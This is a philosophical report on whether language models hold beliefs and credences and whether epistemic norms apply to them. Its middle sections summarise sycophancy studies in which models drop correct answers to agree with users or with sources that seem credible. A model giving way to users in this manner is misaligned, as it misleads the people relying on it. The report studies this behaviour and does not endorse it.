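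The medical test shows how this could happen. Suppose the model is wrong about the test's false positive rate, and only 5% of healthy people test positive. The right answer is then about 0.82. A model that guessed 0.7 without calculating would break Bayes' rule given its own assumptions, but it would be closer to the right answer than a model that correctly calculated 0.43 from those assumptions.

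### Do these results conflict?

These researchers mostly measure different things. Smolin and Wilder mention a model that outputs a 60% probability for an event but turns down a bet on it at two to one. The cut-off for accepting this bet is 33.3%, so the refusal contradicts the stated probability. If the model always refused such bets when its stated probability was below 65% and always accepted them above that, it would be perfectly predictable on Smolin and Wilder's main test, because the test estimates the cut-off from the model's behaviour. On a test like Pal and colleagues', every refusal between 33.3% and 65% would count as a contradiction. Both results would be correct, because the model would have a steady degree of belief but not act on it in the way the payoffs require.

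Smolin and Wilder similarly suggest that the weaker models in their study can have degrees of belief that are not exactly probabilities. If so, the number a model gives when asked shows roughly how strong its belief is, but we can't assume that the model first computes this number and then applies a cut-off to it.

The two studies also test different numbers as the basis for a model's decisions. Yamin and colleagues ask whether one stated probability contains everything relevant to a diagnosis. Smolin and Wilder ask the same of *z* and find that, by their measure, less than 5% is missing for capable models. But for this check they infer *z* from all 16 answers, including the decision they are checking, so it is not surprising that *z* passes more easily than a single report.

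Incoherent probabilities don't prevent *z* from predicting decisions either. An observer can use the risk a model assigns to a patient to predict whether the model will screen that patient, even if this risk is inconsistent with what the model says about smokers. But the observer can't work out the model's view of the patient from its views about smoking. The same is true of people, whose degrees of belief also often break the rules of probability.

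The bets on the wrong side are harder to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's results. Updating on the market's probability, which is itself evidence, doesn't easily explain them, because moving towards that probability would not normally change which side a model should bet on. If a model moves from 60% to 40% because the market's probability is 25%, it should still bet that the event will happen. It should bet the other way only if its estimate falls below 25%.

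Pal and colleagues think two explanations are probably both partly true. Their methods of measuring confidence may miss whatever guides the bets, or the models may have no settled degree of belief. One of their results favours the first. They ran the betting test twice, with different instructions about how much risk to take. The models mostly chose the same sides, with a correlation of around 90%, so something stable was apparently guiding the bets, though not the confidence the models had expressed.

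The models may also have improved. Pal and colleagues tested older models than the most capable ones in Smolin and Wilder's study, which finds that stated probabilities predict stronger models' decisions much better than weaker models' decisions. Improvement is the most likely explanation, but no model appears in both studies, so someone would have to repeat the market test with newer models to confirm it.

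In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six recent small language models, with up to 12 billion parameters. They asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. They then asked it for a decision based on the same evidence, with varying costs for each kind of mistake. The models often made decisions that didn't fit the probabilities they had stated. They also changed those probabilities when given the costs, even though the cost of helping a student doesn't affect whether he will drop out.

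### A formula that would also pass

Even if a capable model's decisions follow from its stated probabilities, it doesn't follow that the model believes anything. The following argument is this report's own. Imagine a short program for the kidney cases that does the following:

1. It calculates logit(risk) = −6 + 0.05 × age, adding 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0.8 if the patient has high blood pressure. The numbers are invented.
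2. When a prompt asks for a probability, it prints the risk.
3. When a prompt asks for a range or a point on a scale, it picks the one that contains the risk.
4. When a prompt asks for a decision, it works out the cut-off and acts if the risk is at least that high.

For a 70-year-old with neither condition, logit(risk) is −2.5, which makes the risk 7.6%. The program would screen this patient at a cut-off of 5% but not at 10%, 20% or 33.3%. It would do the same if the prompt offered bets or specified how bad each mistake would be. Smolin and Wilder's method would therefore predict all 12 of these decisions from the printed number, which is better than it did with any real model. Yet hardly anyone would say that the program believes the patient is probably healthy, because it only calculates a risk and compares it with a cut-off. Good predictions from *z* can't be enough to show that a system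 has beliefs.

A follower of Dennett could accept this result and grant the program a very small amount of belief, as Dennett did with thermostats. Anyone who accepts Bennett's condition has a better reply, because the rule "it screens patients whose risk score is above the cut-off" describes all of the program's behaviour without mentioning belief. Under that condition, a language model would have beliefs only if no such simple rule predicted its outputs as well as *z* does.

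In the kidney cases, a model's decisions may depend mostly on the patient's age, diabetes and blood pressure. A rule based on these might predict the decisions about as well as the model's stated probabilities do, but we don't yet know whether it does. Smolin and Wilder compare their method with more flexible versions of itself, but not with a rule of this kind. The comparison would be easy to make, since the patient profiles contain only about a dozen facts.

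### Do breadth and transfer answer the argument?

The obvious reply is that a capable language model is predictable in all three domains. The risk formula cannot be applied to the transcript of a Werewolf game. To extend the program, someone would need a second formula for detecting liars from what they say and a third for predicting the results of survey experiments. A short list of facts about a transcript seems unlikely to be enough to detect liars. The model's breadth is therefore a good reason to doubt that a simple rule would predict it equally well.

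Smolin and Wilder put more weight on transfer, saying that successful predictions in new domains and framings go beyond what an ordinary statistical predictor could achieve. These predictions do show that *z* works in the same way across different kinds of decision. But the rule that transfers is the one for getting from a degree of belief to a choice. That rule, "act if the probability is at least *τ*", is the same for kidneys and werewolves, so a calculator that applied it would also transfer perfectly.

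The training study by Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues supports this point. They trained small models to keep the probability they had given before seeing the costs, and to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Some of the training examples included a worked calculation. The models became much more consistent, including in domains and framings that were not part of the training. For example, if needless help for a student costs 100 and failing to help one who drops out costs 1,000, the cut-off is

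100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9.1%,

and a model can learn to apply the same formula to loans or machine failures. A model that has learned this will do better on Smolin and Wilder's tests of transfer, whether or not it has beliefs about students, loans or machines.

Breadth isn't enough by itself either. Another program could work out its "probability" by numbering each letter in a case description by its place in the alphabet, adding the numbers and keeping the last two digits. If the total is 48,237, the program reports 37%. It always reports the same number for the same case, and it decides by comparing that number with the cut-off in the prompt. This program covers kidneys, werewolves, survey experiments and any other subject, and its decisions transfer perfectly. It even passes both tests that Yamin and colleagues use, because its decisions depend only on the number it reports and become more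 likely as that number rises. But nobody would think it had beliefs about any of these subjects.

In Dennett's strategy, an observer first works out what a system ought to believe in its situation, and then predicts what it will do. Smolin and Wilder skip the first step and infer *z* from the model's other answers. Their study is a good test of whether a model acts on its degrees of belief, but it doesn't test whether an observer could have predicted those degrees of belief from what the model had read.

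Researchers could test this by predicting *z* before looking at the model's answers. If they added diabetes to a patient's profile, *z* should rise, and if they only reworded the profile, it should stay roughly the same. The letter-counting program would fail this test. The experiments by Chen and colleagues come closer to such a test because they examine how models respond to new evidence. They suggest that people who assume a model reasons perfectly will sometimes predict its answers wrongly, and will do better if they learn its rules of thumb. Similarly, we can better predict what the boy at the lemonade stand will do once we know he is bad at subtraction.

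The imaginary risk formula responds to evidence, but only about kidneys, while the imaginary letter-counting program handles any subject but ignores the evidence, so each would fail a test that the other passes. A system that responded sensibly to evidence on almost any subject and acted accordingly would be much harder to dismiss as a calculator, because nobody could state a short rule that predicted it. By Dennett's standard it would be a believer. Smolin and Wilder recognize that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A sceptic who denied that even this system had beliefs would need a reason that doesn't depend on prediction, such as Street's requirement that a believer take the evidence as a reason, or Fodor's that each belief be a separate inner cause.

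## Whether epistemic norms apply to a language model

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the capital of Australia is Canberra. She replies that she thinks it is Sydney, and the chatbot agrees. We don't need a theory of belief to say that its new answer is false. Saying that the chatbot ought not to have changed its mind is a further criticism. That criticism might also apply to a person who gave in so easily, but it doesn't apply to a faulty thermometer, which we can fault only for giving a false reading.

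Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she violates norms of rationality that apply to her, whereas a toaster is arational because those norms don't apply to it. We can't tell which a model is by counting its mistakes. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, point out that children make things up and give irrelevant answers, yet nobody concludes that they have no minds.

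### What would show that a model takes evidence as a reason?

On Sharon Street's constitutive takings account, a model has beliefs only if it takes evidence as a reason, and a change in output isn't enough to show that it does. The imaginary formula for kidney disease gives a higher risk when someone enters diabetes, but it doesn't take diabetes as a reason for anything.

A more revealing test would be how a model responds when something casts doubt on its evidence. Suppose it reads a scan report and concludes that a patient has a broken wrist. If it then learns that the report belongs to somebody else, it should withdraw the conclusion, even though nothing has shown that the wrist is sound. It should also withdraw any advice it based on the conclusion, but keep what it learned from other sources. If the clinic often mixes up its patients, the model should give the report less weight from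 the start. The patient's hope that his wrist is broken, so that he can miss an exam, should not affect the conclusion.

These tests concern behaviour, so they can't settle whether taking something as a reason also involves a kind of experience. But a model that failed them badly would be unlikely to count as a believer on either Sharon Street's account or Dennett's.

Ben, who counts only what is amusing as a reason to believe in life on the moon, would ignore the scan report. Sycophancy, a model's excessive agreement with users, could be similar. If a model counted only pleasing the user as a reason for its answer to some question, the constitutive takings account would imply that it had no belief about the answer. But the chatbot may instead have changed its answer about Australia because it treated the user's opinion as evidence and gave it too much weight. It would then be more like the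 astrologer, who has beliefs but holds them for bad reasons.

### Agreement or evidence?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to find out which explanation is right. They gave multiple-choice questions to Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. They then added a sentence supporting a wrong answer and varied its source. In one version the user claims to believe the answer, and in others it comes from a friend, a professor, a textbook or a tool the model uses to look things up.

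The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as a professor, than when it came from the user. If they were only trying to please the user, the professor's opinion should have had little effect. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate. When the user and a source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source that seemed more trustworthy.

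It can be reasonable to give up a correct answer. Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and a model is 90% sure of A, with its remaining doubt spread evenly over the others. A source that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are also spread evenly, says B. To compare the two answers, we multiply the model's confidence in each by the chance that the source would say B if that answer were right:

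- for A, 0.9 × 0.033 ≈ 0.03;
- for B, 0.033 × 0.9 ≈ 0.03.

The model should now assign A and B equal probability. If the source were right only 20% of the time, the figures would be 0.24 and 0.007, and the model should slightly raise its probability for A. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support available at the time rather than by whether the new answer is true.

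They also varied who would see the answer. They told a model either that the user would see it or that only an independent grader would, and that its score depended only on accuracy. The user's opinion influenced the answer about as much when only the grader would see it as when the user would. Separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer and could use this information when it mattered to another task.

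This is good evidence that these models are not much like Ben, but it isn't conclusive. Training may have given them a habit of agreeing that no longer depends on who is watching. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend. That may be deference to the user, although a second-hand report is arguably weaker evidence anyway.

In another comparison, half the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and the added sentence supported the right answer. The two Claude models had very different rates.

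| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also tended not to accept corrections from credible sources. Its two rates differ by only 6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. So a model can resist its users without being good at distinguishing strong support from weak support.

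Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism in two small models with public weights. In each, they identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to agreeing with users, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. When they repeated the original search with different examples of sycophancy, 70–85% were the same. Sycophancy and deference to reliable sources therefore seem to share only part of their mechanism.

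A user's opinion can be evidence, so pressure that carries no information is also worth testing. For *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) wrote 36 scenarios, each about a claim such as "The patient should receive antibiotics." They independently varied whether the prompt contained a relevant new fact and whether someone with a stake in the matter pressed for a particular conclusion. They scored each effect from −1 to 1, where a positive score means that answers moved towards the favoured conclusion more often than away from it. The scores for a small model, Qwen3-8B, depended on the task.

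| What the model gave | Effect of evidence | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement that it supports the claim, opposes it or is uncertain | 0.352 | 0.116 |
| A recommendation about what to do | −0.042 (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.182 |

The model's judgements responded mainly to evidence, while its recommendations responded only to pressure. A believer who took the evidence as a reason should have let it affect both. But this result is fragile, because in another run with the same model and scenarios, evidence also affected the recommendations more than pressure did.

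*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes tests of 19 models, many of which moved towards the user's opinion even when it contradicted evidence in the prompt. So the findings about the four commercial models may not hold for others. On Sharon Street's account, one model might have a belief about a question while another is only agreeing with its user.

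### Training for truth

Hofweber and colleagues think that the norms that apply to a model depend on its training. They focus on coherence norms, which require a believer's beliefs to fit together. They take for granted that a model has inner states that represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief is defective simply because it is false. Imagining is different, since someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't one.
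2. When developers train a model only to predict text, its inner states are defective only if they predict text badly. If a false but simpler picture of the world helped the model to predict better, nothing would be wrong with that picture.
3. Developers can then train the model further, using human ratings that reward truthful answers. Its states can thereby acquire the function of being true, and so become beliefs.
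4. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a system whose states have this function ought to avoid contradictions.
5. Coherence norms therefore apply to models trained for truthfulness, but not in general to models trained only to predict text.

They allow other ways for a state to acquire this function, such as connecting the model to a camera or deliberately choosing true texts for its training. It isn't enough for the texts to be true by accident.

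They extend the argument to degrees of belief using a result by James Joyce. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between a believer's credences and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Suppose a model's credence is 0.7 that a patient is ill and 0.5 that he is not. These should add up to 1. If he is ill, the score is

(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.34,

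and if he isn't, it is 0.74. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, so they would be more accurate either way. Joyce proved that something similar is true of any credences that break the rules of probability. A system that aims at accuracy therefore ought to follow those rules.

The argument is weakest in moving from a function to a norm. A weather station's two sensors may read 18 and 23 degrees in the same room. Its designers meant both readings to be true. Both can't be true, but we would call the station faulty, not irrational. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that the readings aren't beliefs because they play no part in reasoning. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why having a function would give a believer a reason to do anything. For example, Willoughby's body has the function of storing fat, but he has no reason to want it to store fat.

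It is also unclear which function the ratings give a model. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. According to research that Shapira and colleagues cite, people also give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. If the ratings determine what a model's states are for, some of those states may be there partly to please people. Hofweber and colleagues describe a similar conflict between predicting text and being truthful. Since the internet is full of contradictions, a model that contradicts itself could count as failing to be coherent or as having learned well from its training text.

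They do not think that norms for *changing* beliefs apply to present models. People get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from others, and in 2024 they were unsure what would count as evidence for a model. This part of their case has since become less convincing. A model that runs a program and reads the error message has learned something about the program, and the models that Shapira and colleagues tested responded strongly to the results of a lookup tool. Cappelen and Dever hold that models do have evidence that justifies their beliefs. A critic could still say that the model only receives more text when it reads the error message, even though the message is evidence for the programmer.

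### How confident is the model?

We can't accuse a model of having incoherent credences without a way to find out what they are. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that *p*?" and looking at the probabilities the model gives to possible replies. They define its credence as

cr(*p*) = Pr(assent) / [Pr(assent) + Pr(dissent)],

where assent includes replies such as "yes" and "sure", and dissent includes replies such as "no".

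Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street (2024) reject a principle of this form in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They object that the formula ignores replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, "no" 0.1 and "unsure" 0.6. The formula makes its credence 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, although its most likely reply is "unsure".

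Hofweber and colleagues leave out such replies on purpose, so that they can ask whether a model's hedging matches its confidence. That would be difficult if the hedging helped to define the confidence. This is a sensible reason, but it doesn't show that the formula measures confidence. Keeling and Street also note that two questions with the same meaning can get different probabilities. If a model's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.2, the fault may lie with the model or with the wording of the questions.

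Researchers can instead ask a question many times and count the answers, but the result depends on a setting called temperature, which the user can choose. Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and gives "yes" a probability of 75% at a temperature of 1, or odds of 3 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so "yes" rises to 90%, and doubling it takes their square root, so "yes" falls to about 63%. The model's weights, which presumably contain whatever beliefs it has, don't change. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, but think researchers still need a reason to believe the frequencies reveal a credence.

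Keeling and Street conclude that scientists who write about a model's confidence usually mean it literally, that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if models do have them, the usual methods may not measure them. The last conclusion is about methods like those above. It casts less doubt on Smolin and Wilder's method, which infers a number from some answers and tests it on others. But Keeling and Street understand a credence as a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour, and good predictions alone wouldn't establish that a model has one.

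### Whose goals could count?

If training for truthfulness doesn't explain why a model ought to follow the evidence, Cowie's theory might. It bases the reason to follow the evidence on goals, so we have to ask whose goals could count.

Users have an interest in accurate models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how a chatbot could mislead even a perfectly rational person who is trying to discover a pattern. She tells the chatbot her guess, and it gives her examples chosen to fit that guess. If she takes them for independent evidence, she becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth. Her goals give her a reason to check the examples or choose a different chatbot. Developers want their products to be safe and to sell, which gives them a reason to train accurate models.

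But these are reasons for people. A hiker's wish to get home gives her a reason to buy an accurate map and the publisher a reason to print one, but it doesn't give the map a reason to be accurate. Other people's goals can give an employee reasons, but normally because she wants to keep her job or cares about her customers. Cowie also allows for goals that someone *should* have, so an instrumentalist might say that a chatbot should want to help its user. If that means only that developers should build it to be helpful, the reason is still theirs. If it means that the chatbot is at fault for not caring, we need an explanation of why that demand applies to it.

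That leaves the model's own goals, if it has any. The aim of its training isn't automatically one of them, just as leaving descendants isn't automatically a goal of people. A model working as an agent is the best candidate for having goals. Suppose one is repairing a program, and we can predict what it does by ascribing to it the goal of making the tests pass. If it has the wrong belief about which file contains the error, it will edit the wrong file. Kornblith's argument about the shopper with two toasters applies here, since accurate beliefs would serve almost any goal the agent might have. Someone who accepts both Dennett's theory and Cowie's should therefore conclude that such an agent has reason to follow the evidence, at least while it has the goal.

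Even a model whose only goal was to please its user would have some reason to follow the evidence, because it would do better if it knew what people like to hear and which lies they are likely to discover. That goal may give it a reason to *say* that the capital of Australia is Sydney, but not usually a reason to believe it. So on Cowie's theory, a sycophantic answer might come from a well-informed model with the wrong goal, in which case the fault would be in what it tells people, not in what it believes.

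On Cowie's theory, a chatbot with no goals of its own has no reason to believe anything. If we can interpret a chatbot equally well as having different goals, some of its reasons may be as unsettled as Ella's.

### Grading without norms

We may not need epistemic norms to evaluate language models. We grade thermometers for accuracy without asking what they ought to believe, and we could treat language models the same way. Hofweber and colleagues call this the deflationary sense of "rational", in which a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, by whatever means.

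*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses such grading to measure sycophancy. It asks a model for a probability in three versions of a case: with no opinion in the prompt, with another person's opinion, and with the user's. If the answers were 70%, 80% and 90%, the rise from 80% to 90% would be the extra effect of the opinion being the user's. *BASIL* also checks whether a model's probabilities fit together as Bayes' rule requires. It calls the probabilities "behavioral commitments" and doesn't assume that they match any inner state.

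Grading can even distinguish bad luck from carelessness. A doctor who trusts an excellent laboratory isn't careless if it makes a rare mistake. We can likewise mark a model down for following a stranger's guess but not for following a reliable source that happened to be wrong. Such grading is probably all anyone needs to choose a model, improve it or decide when to trust it.

Holding a believer to a norm also involves expecting them to respond to good criticism. When we tell Jay that he is ignoring his host's phone call, we expect him to change his mind because he sees that we are right. We can't criticise a thermometer in this way, only repair or replace it. It is less clear whether we can criticise language models in this way, because they often change their answers when people criticise them. But in some of the tests by Shapira and colleagues, models often give up the right answer when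 the user asks "Are you sure?" and then supports a wrong one. If a model yields as readily to bad criticism as to good, it isn't responding to whether the criticism is right.

Researchers could test whether a model responds to the soundness of criticism by giving it sound and unsound criticism in equally confident words and comparing how often it changes its answer. A defender of the deflationary answer could treat the result as just another measure of performance. But if a model reliably accepted sound criticism, rejected unsound criticism and applied the corrections to later questions, it would be doing much of what leads us to hold one another to norms. The defender would then have to say what people have that the model lacks, such as goals of their own or the experience of taking something as a reason.
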